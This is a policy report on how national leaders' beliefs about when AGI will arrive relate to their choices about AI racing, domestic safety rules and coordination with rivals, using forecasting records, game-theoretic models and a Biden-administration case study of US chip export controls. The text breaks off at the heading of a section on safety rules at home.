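# National leaders' AI timeline beliefs and their support for safety cooperation

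## What leaders' AI timelines are and how they can be compared

An AI timeline is a belief about when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability, usually human level or beyond. Presidents, ministers, party officials and the heads of AI companies express such beliefs in speeches, interviews, testimony and official documents. Some of them also decide how fast their countries or firms build AI, what safety rules to impose, and whether to talk with rivals. Whether their beliefs and decisions are related is a question more about political behaviour than about computing, since a president may act on a date that is wrong. It is hard to answer because leaders mean different things by the same words and often have reasons to say things they do not fully believe.

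### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but people use the term for very different levels of capability. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, the first listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI by output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports from December 2024 described a cruder test, agreed between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

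The directors of a new institute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, define AGI differently, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make this kind of standard measurable. They compare AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities that psychologists already test in people, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. That gap means GPT-5 is not AGI by this standard, though someone who cares about economic output might overlook it if the system could still do the work.

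People who work on national security often want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be defined by its effects. In September 2025, about 80 officials, researchers and company staff met in the United States Capitol under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), one speaker described AGI as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power. Another called advanced systems "deception machines" that could leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third meant a system that could "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research.

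Two other terms refer to AI above the human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. "Powerful AI" is the term that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to AGI. He uses it to mean AI that is above the level of a Nobel prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. The Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" since 2026 as a name for AI in general, so that name has a different meaning from both terms and does not imply a forecast.

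### How a definition moves a date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses two definitions of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg thought it could come in roughly two years. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. A journalist could therefore have accurately reported either "AGI in two years" or "AGI in five to eight years" from the same interview, depending on the definition used.

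Two speakers' timelines can differ by only a few years and still mean very different things. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, responded that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. About a week later Legg told the *Financial Times* that such announcements were premature. He stood by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Definitions explain some of this difference, since DeepMind's bar is higher than OpenAI's. But Legg also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition, so agreeing on a definition would not settle the disagreement about the model itself.

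Even specialists who answer in calm conditions are sensitive to wording. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked about two definitions of human-level performance. Under the first, unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under the second, people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. But in the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined estimate gave a 50% chance of meeting the first definition by 2047 and the second by 2116. It also gave a 10% chance of meeting the first by 2027. Someone citing the survey could therefore accurately say 2027, 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition and probability they choose.

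This is why a bare date is of little use for comparing leaders. The date needs its definition and, where the speaker gave one, its probability. With those attached, a coarse sorting is enough:

- A **short** timeline puts arrival within about five years of the statement.
- A **medium** timeline puts it between five and fifteen years away.
- A **long** timeline puts it later than that, or never.
- An **undated** timeline names no date.

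Timelines run from the date of the statement, so "by 2030" was a medium timeline in 2020 and is a short one in 2026. Legg's interview counts as short for minimal AGI and medium for full AGI. A government that writes about AGI without giving a year may expect it soon, expect it late, or have no settled view, so it belongs in the undated group rather than the long one.

### How forecasts have fared

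The recent record gives little reason to dismiss short AI timelines as salesmanship or to trust long ones as sober. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

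Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

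Todd's scoring is limited because it mixes formal forecasts with informal remarks, some of them Todd's own, and mostly covers test scores and revenue. On the wider economy, the cautious forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* rates forecasts for 2025 alone more favorably. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, and the one bad miss was a 20-percentage-point underestimate on a cybersecurity test. In both reviews, most errors underestimated the pace of progress. These results don't settle when AGI will come, on anyone's definition, but they do mean that a leader who stated a short timeline in 2024 or 2025 was not being unreasonable on that ground alone.

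The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of forecasters that raised its expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A politician whose stated date moved closer in those months may simply have been responding to the same news as everyone else.

### Racing, regulation and coordination

This report distinguishes three policy outcomes. Racing means speeding up AI development, or holding rivals back, to reach advanced AI first. Its best-known instrument is export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad. Safety regulation means binding domestic rules on the testing, release or security of advanced AI, especially frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. International coordination means agreements,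 shared standards or channels of communication between states on AI risk, including the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Governments do not fit on a single scale from racing to cooperating, because one government can do both at the same time. On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. On 1 November the United States joined China and more than two dozen other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that Britain had arranged. Classifying the Biden administration as only "for racing" or only "for safety" would leave out part of this record.

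Not every form of competition is a race. Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* summarises an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania where participants called the "AGI race" ill-defined, with shifting timelines and no clear idea of victory. According to the summary, American firms were chasing AGI while China gave priority to spreading existing models through its economy and government. A state can compete by subsidising AI in factories without holding any view about AGI. Coordination is ambiguous too. One option that the Federation of American Scientists drew from its roundtable is closer work with allies on advanced AI, but a government can do that while refusing to speak to its main rival. The relevant measure here is therefore coordination with rivals.

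Four questions, then, make leaders comparable across very different political systems:

1. What date did the leader state, with what definition, and to whom?
2. What did the leader, and the government or company behind the leader, say and do about racing?
3. What did they say and do about domestic safety rules?
4. What did they say and do about coordination with rivals?

Each of the last three covers both statements and actions because the two so often differ. Calling for safety rules is easy, and a company that does so may still lobby against the bill that contains them.

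### Why public statements are weak evidence

The first question includes the audience because many stated timelines serve the speaker's interests. Executives, for example, use them to raise money. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang's announcement was his second of the kind in 2026. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come, so Huang was praising both a customer's product and his own. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* argues that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually set a much lower bar for it than the public would. Several speakers at the Pennsylvania conference thought that commercial incentives were increasing talk of an AGI race, much as they had increased talk of cyber conflict a decade before.

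Interests can also give people a reason to play down a company's progress, as when Legg, who works for a competitor of OpenAI, had a strong reason to deny that OpenAI had got there first. Such motives call for caution but do not prove insincerity. Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies do hold the views their chief executives express. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic ran this survey on its own employees, who may have joined because they already believed in fast progress and who gain if investors believe in it. Still, answering a staff survey is very different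 from pitching to investors, and it would be odd for a company's engineers to say they expected their own jobs to change this much if they did not believe it.

Officials' stated timelines may also be bargaining positions. A minister may call AGI imminent to win a budget, or play it down to avoid looking anxious in front of a rival. Chinese Communist Party documents are hard to interpret because their drafters use set phrases that many people work on, and a new phrase may record a compromise between ministries more than any one leader's expectation. The useful evidence in these documents is often a change in wording, but such changes rarely include a year.

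Leaders may choose a policy first and then adopt a timeline that supports it. Someone who wants tighter chip controls will find a short timeline useful because it makes delay look dangerous. Someone who dislikes regulation may prefer a long timeline because it makes rules look premature, or a short one because they can argue that rules would let a rival win. In all these cases, the belief would match the policy without having caused it.

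### What would count as influence

A match between a leader's timeline and policy therefore does not by itself show that the timeline influenced the policy. To conclude that it did, one would want to see the belief change before the policy and to rule out other explanations. It would be good evidence if a minister who had opposed testing rules for years came to expect AGI within three years, told colleagues so in private, and then backed the rules without an intervening election, scandal or industry campaign. If the same minister had always backed the rules and began to mention AGI only when the bill reached parliament, the timeline would look like an argument adopted to support an existing position. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight than self-serving ones, and memoirs, minutes and sworn testimony deserve more weight than speeches.

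When leaders support safety measures, two explanations other than a short timeline are especially hard to rule out. First, a striking new model can shorten everyone's timeline and, in the same week, show officials a concrete danger, such as an ability to break into computer systems. If rules follow, the danger alone may have prompted them. Second, a person can favour precautions without believing in any particular date. At the Capitol roundtable, some participants warned against basing policy on any single timeline because past ones had failed so badly, but participants broadly agreed that the uncertainty itself strengthened the case for early planning. Support for safety measures is therefore not a sign of a short timeline. It is also unclear which policy a short timeline should produce, since formal models of AI competition provide reasons both to race and to reach an agreement.

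## Why a short timeline could lead to racing or to agreement

Two rival countries may each gain by speeding up AI while the other holds back, yet both lose out if both speed up. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument that a short timeline leads to racing usually starts from it. The table gives one country's payoffs for a year of restraint or of racing, and only their relative sizes matter.

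| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Race** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the countries choose only once, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

This can change if the countries choose every year. Suppose each restrains until the other races, then races every year after that. A country that races first gets 5 once and then 1 a year, instead of 3 a year. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how much later years count. Governments discount the future, so a payoff next year is worth only a fraction d of the same payoff now. Each year there is also a chance h that one side wins the race, after which the loser can no longer retaliate. Next year's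 payoff therefore has a weight of w = d(1 − h) relative to this year's.

Restraint for as long as the race lasts is then worth R/(1 − w), and breaking the arrangement is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Restraint is the better choice when

d(1 − h) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 0.5. With d at 0.95 and h at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years, the left-hand side is 0.855 and restraint holds easily, with a total value of 20.7 against 10.9 for racing. If h is instead 0.5, an average wait of two years, the left-hand side is 0.475 and restraint narrowly fails (5.7 against 5.9), because a threat to retaliate next year deters little when there may be no next year in which to carry it out.

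But a short timeline doesn't always have this effect. With these payoffs, restraint remains the better choice until h reaches about 0.47, an average wait of just over two years. A leader who expected AGI in five years on average would still do better to restrain. How much the winner gains can matter more than when AGI arrives. If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival were 21 rather than 5, the right-hand side would rise to 0.9, and restraint would no longer be the better choice even with a ten-year wait. So two leaders with the same timeline could reasonably disagree about racing if one expects the winner to dominate the world and the other expects it to gain a few years' lead in software.

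### When racing endangers both sides

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out the risk that racing itself causes a disaster. Suppose that if either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, that lowers both countries' payoffs by 10. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − 10p, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. If p is above 0.2, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. This is true even if they choose only once and neither can retaliate, so the country's choice no longer depends on the date.

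Mutual racing also remains stable, because once the rival is racing, the danger exists anyway, and a country that joins in gets 1 − 10p rather than −10p. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but neither wants to be the only one restraining. Game theorists call a game with these two stable outcomes a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone.

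At p = 0.3, a country should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. At p = 0.6, 20% is enough. Greater fear of losing raises the level of trust required. If restraining alone were worth −8 instead of 0, before accounting for the catastrophe, the country would need to be 90% sure at p = 0.3 that its rival would restrain. Restraint can therefore be stable only if leaders perceive enough danger, and even then a government will risk it only if it trusts its rival enough.

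Agreement also requires both leaders to see the danger. If one thinks the probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.5, the first will race in a single-round game whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, will race too, despite having the higher estimate of the risk.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps its normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Before subtracting c, the expected gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100,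 B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than this gain, but if c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Their second model adds time. AGI arrives in each round with some probability, here again called h, and until then countries earn ordinary returns from AI: C each if both keep to the normal pace, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country must stick to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

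h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Abraham and colleagues list a distant AGI among the conditions that make restraint easier, but their inequality implies that this is true only when the prize outweighs the danger. Suppose the gain from accelerating is still 16. If c is 10 and restraint earns 2 more per round in the meantime, restraint is stable only while h is below 25%. If c is 20 and acceleration earns 2 more per round, restraint is stable only when h is above 33%. In the second case, countries pursue ordinary profits when AGI is distant, but the catastrophe outweighs those profits when AGI is near. The same change in timeline can therefore push a government towards racing or towards agreement, depending on whether it thinks the prize or the danger is larger.

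This model assumes that both countries agree about the prize and the danger, and that governments control how fast their companies develop AI. Neither assumption is obviously true of the United States and China. The model also holds h fixed whatever the countries do, although restraint would presumably delay AGI.

The writer Hunter Ash has argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, responds with a model in which that figure is right only if losing control of AI is no worse than winning is good. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable at a 10% chance of doom. The post correctly points out that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But as the worked example shows, a worse defeat still raises the amount of trust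 that restraint requires, so Ash's concern remains.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as starting in a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. Contrary to the textbook result that repetition helps cooperation, adding repeated play makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike. As in the other models, danger could make cooperation possible, in this case an existential risk that accumulates over time.

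### How competition affects safety

The analysis so far gives countries only two options, but developers can also reduce safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of this. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

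If two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity don't know their own or each other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance is 80% with five teams, and zero with two teams and half the enmity. If the two fully hostile teams learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

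Armstrong and colleagues' model contains no timeline, so it can't show that a short one causes recklessness, but a short timeline could matter indirectly. Research groups don't really know their own capability until they know how hard AI is to build. They might find out as AGI gets closer, which the model suggests would be dangerous. A short timeline might also increase enmity. But diplomacy can reduce enmity, and the paper recommends building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

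*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) treats the length of the race as a variable, W, the number of rounds. Each round yields a benefit b from products sold along the way, and finishing first yields a much larger prize B. Safe developers pay a cost c each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move at a higher speed s, but they have a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out their gains. A monitor may also catch them in any round, with probability p_fo, and they then earn nothing for that round. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever is doing best.

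The length of the race determines whether the prize or the income from each round matters more. In one set of runs, the prize was 10,000 and the income was 4 per round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the income. Over a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 per round and hardly matters.

In a short race, unsafe development took over unless a setback was very likely. Whether a regulator should step in depended on the size of the risk. The players as a group do better with safety when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, this creates three ranges:

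- Below a 33% risk, the group gains from speed, and safety rules make it worse off.
- Between 33% and 78%, the group would gain from safety but its members race anyway, so regulation helps.
- Above 78%, the players become cautious without regulation.

In a long race, players tend to be safe. Where the risk is low they can be too safe for their own good, so in the model looser monitoring and more risk-taking would be better. With more competitors in a short race, the range that needs regulation grows and the range in which players become cautious on their own disappears. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know whether advanced AI will come early or late, but not the exact date.

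These thresholds are a poor guide to real catastrophes because they leave out harm to the public. In the main model, a setback harms only the developer who took the risk, and even when the researchers spread the harm more widely, it reaches only competitors. A 30% risk may be reasonable when a company could lose only its investment, but not when the public could face a disaster. Counting harm to the public would make regulation worthwhile at much lower risks. The model also assumes a regulator with authority over every player. Governments have that authority over companies at home, but no one has it over the United States and China. A short timeline may therefore strengthen the case for domestic safety rules without making an international agreement any easier.

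### Bargaining while power shifts

Two governments that want an agreement have to settle its terms and then enforce it. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because each has more to lose from retaliation. But the terms are harder to settle, because each side will live with them for longer and so has more reason to hold out for a better deal. If this applies to AI, a short timeline should make governments less confident that an agreement will last but quicker to accept imperfect terms.

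A large and sudden change in power creates a more serious problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that a state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Its rival may then prefer to fight now, even though both would be better off with a deal. AGI could be an extreme example. A country that expected to have superintelligence in two years could promise to share the benefits, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had won. The problem depends on the expected size and speed of the change, so a government that expects AGI in ten years, followed within months by military dominance, has much more to fear than one that expects AGI in three years, followed by decades of slow adoption.

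In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider whether such fears could lead to a preventive war over AI. They give several reasons for doubt. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on a rival's AI programme might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the first reason would disappear if leaders came to believe in short timelines. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that a race would make war more likely in any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

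Two chapters of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, disagree about whether it would be safer to reach AGI quickly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell what their rivals can do. In her view, fast progress that others can observe would shorten that period, and AGI could then help governments predict how a crisis would develop. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which all allow the companies to relax their safeguards if others relax theirs.

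Kreps favours speed but assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage wants globally verified safety standards but expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Two scholars are weak evidence about presidents' views, but they show that a person can combine a short timeline with caution, or a long one with acceleration, without contradiction.

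Kreps's argument depends on openness, and a race gives countries reasons to be secretive. The argument conflicts less than it seems to with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk, because the two concern different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close behind can make a developer cut safety, while learning that the rival is obeying a safety agreement makes it easier to obey as well. But an inspection good enough to establish compliance might also reveal capability.

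### The argument for racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument for racing in detail before rejecting it. It has four assumptions:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to take control over everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
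4. Some other country is already racing or is likely to.

Only the first of these beliefs is about timelines. A leader could believe that AGI will arrive in two years and still reject racing, either because they expect power to be widely shared or because they think no rival is trying to get there first.

Advocates of racing have three further arguments. If AGI will cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. Slowing down might not help safety much, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may need them as research assistants. And AI that improves AI could cause an intelligence explosion, turning a small lead into an overwhelming one.

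Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply first that making AI follow its developers' intentions, which researchers call alignment, would not remove most of the dangers. A government could still misuse AGI to dominate others, a rival could start a war to prevent this, a series of rapid disruptions could break down institutions, and people could gradually hand power to AI systems. Preventing these takes laws, negotiations and public debate, which AI can speed up far less than it can speed up research. They also argue that racing undermines safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous model is also of little use if the developer cannot stop without falling behind.

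The argument about research time is plausible but not decisive. If researchers learn much more from advanced systems than from today's, extra time would be most valuable just before the dangerous stage. That would favour moving quickly at first and slowing down later, but this plan works only if a country can still slow down then.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that an agreement to restrain AI would be very unstable, because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first. He recommended that the United States instead build a healthy lead and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Amodei's case for export controls also relies on democracies staying ahead.

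Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then have to accept American terms or lose a conflict that did only acceptable damage. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States. The plan is most convincing for a country with a large and secure lead. A smaller lead leaves less time for safety work, and if the rival is close behind, the plan becomes an ordinary race.

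A second dispute is about whether the winner would dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may require a lead of many generations of AI rather than one. Rivals can copy or steal models, and if they expect to lose everything they can sabotage data centres. An intelligence explosion could create a huge lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Fearon argues that even AGI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons or block them all, so a nuclear-armed loser would remain dangerous to attack. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so they may still attack if they wrongly think a rival is close to a disarming first strike.

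Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in a series of payoff tables. At first, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then cut mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, cut racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain, and raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers further. With these changes, the game becomes a stag hunt.

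These numbers were chosen to show an order of preference, so the conclusion is only as strong as the reasons for each change. Cutting the payoff for mutual racing does not change the kind of game. Only the last change makes restraint clearly better, and it assumes governments can make cooperation work, which Aschenbrenner denies.

The hardest question for opponents of racing is what to do if a rival will race regardless, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on it. They say that no rival's decision is certain and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In July 2025, they did not think a true AGI race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China was racing to superintelligence. If they are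 right, announcing a race could help start one, but if China is racing, restraint could leave a country in the worst position in each of these games.

Governments can make restraint less risky without relying on goodwill by inspecting each other's compliance, imposing sanctions on violators or threatening to sabotage a project that goes too far. Each method has problems. Two other contributors to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to economic and military secrets. Sabotage could escalate into war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether threatening it is wise.

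Some cooperation needs little trust. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends an alternative to both racing and restraint, in which the United States prepares to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, for example by making its AI industry more resilient and countering rivals' military AI.

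### What the cases can test

These theories make different predictions about leaders who hold short timelines.

| If policy depends mainly on | Leaders with short timelines should | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Race more and coordinate less than leaders with longer timelines | Leaders with similar dates and definitions choose opposite policies |
| The date and the perceived danger | Seek agreement if they think a catastrophe is likely, and race if they do not | Leaders' views on danger make no difference to their policy |
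| Trust in the rival | Race despite fearing a catastrophe, until talks or inspections make the rival's restraint believable | Better inspections or contacts do not increase support for an agreement |
| A sudden shift in power | Try to hold the rival back, and give little weight to promises about the future | They accept long-term promises that nobody can enforce |
| The need for domestic rules in a short race | Support binding safety rules at home, even without an international agreement | They oppose such rules although they think the danger is serious |
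| Ordinary profit and power | Follow the same policies as leaders with longer timelines | Policy changes after a leader's timeline does, with no change in commercial interests |

The date-only prediction is the easiest to test, because it requires only a leader's timeline and record. Testing the predictions about danger and trust also requires knowing how likely the leader thinks a catastrophe is and whether the leader believes the rival would keep an agreement. Leaders speak about these even less precisely than about dates, so when one refuses to negotiate, it is often unclear whether the leader doubts the danger or distrusts the rival. A change in policy can help separate the two. If a leader who has long warned of loss of control agrees to talks only after the rival accepts inspections, distrust was probably the obstacle. If the same leader agrees after a frightening accident, with no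 new reason to trust the rival, a change in perceived danger is the better explanation.

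## The Biden administration, 2023 to January 2025

From late 2023, the Biden administration was cutting China off from advanced AI chips while talking to it about AI risk. The evidence on whether officials did this because they expected AGI soon comes largely from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser for the whole term, and Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI. Buchanan made the clearer forecast, but only after leaving office.

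### What they expected, and when they said so

Sullivan's fullest statement in office was *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), a speech to military and intelligence officers on 24 October 2024. He described a wide split among experts. Some thought that AI would keep improving exponentially and could transform the world "well within this decade", while others thought that progress had stalled or soon would. Sullivan did not take a side or predict a date, and said that the government had to be ready for the whole range of outcomes in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. He also quoted Biden's usual line that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last 50, which is not a forecast about AGI.

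Sullivan sounded more urgent as the term ended. When asked at a press briefing on 13 January 2025 what the greatest threat to national security was, he named the speed of AI rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A few days later he gave an interview to the news site Axios, whose *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He also told Axios, "I personally am not an AI doomer."

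In March 2025, about six weeks after leaving the White House, Buchanan appeared on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, and was trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take this seriously. That is a short timeline, but transformative AI is a looser target than AGI. The term usually describes AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and a system might do that without matching people at most tasks.

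Sullivan was more cautious that summer in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He called powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that governments had to plan for, but said it was not certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He said he had treated it the same way in office, and the October 2024 speech supports this.

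Former officials can speak more freely because they are no longer negotiating with China or Congress, but they also have a record to defend. Sullivan criticised Trump's chip sales in the podcast interview, which he gave about a week after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Buchanan's March 2025 forecast doesn't establish what he believed in 2022, when the Biden administration made its most important decision about AI and China, although he may well have held the same view for years.

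### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The department said it was acting because China could use the chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out surveillance, and it did not mention AGI.

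The controls had a new aim. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, American officials had tried for years to keep China one or two generations behind in semiconductors. In September 2022 Sullivan said instead that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He called the approach "small yard, high fence", which The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) explains as strong protection for a few critical technologies.

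The administration then expanded its export controls. Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed under the 2022 limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data-exchange speed and set limits on processing power instead, which covered the new chips too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the high-speed memory that AI chips depend on and to more chipmaking tools. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it announced limits on chip sales to most of the world.

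The stated reasons for the controls also changed. By October 2024 Sullivan was describing them as a way to limit rivals' access to the chips needed to train and use frontier AI with national security implications. WIRED reports that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Near the end of the term, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as "speed bumps".

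### Safety rules at home

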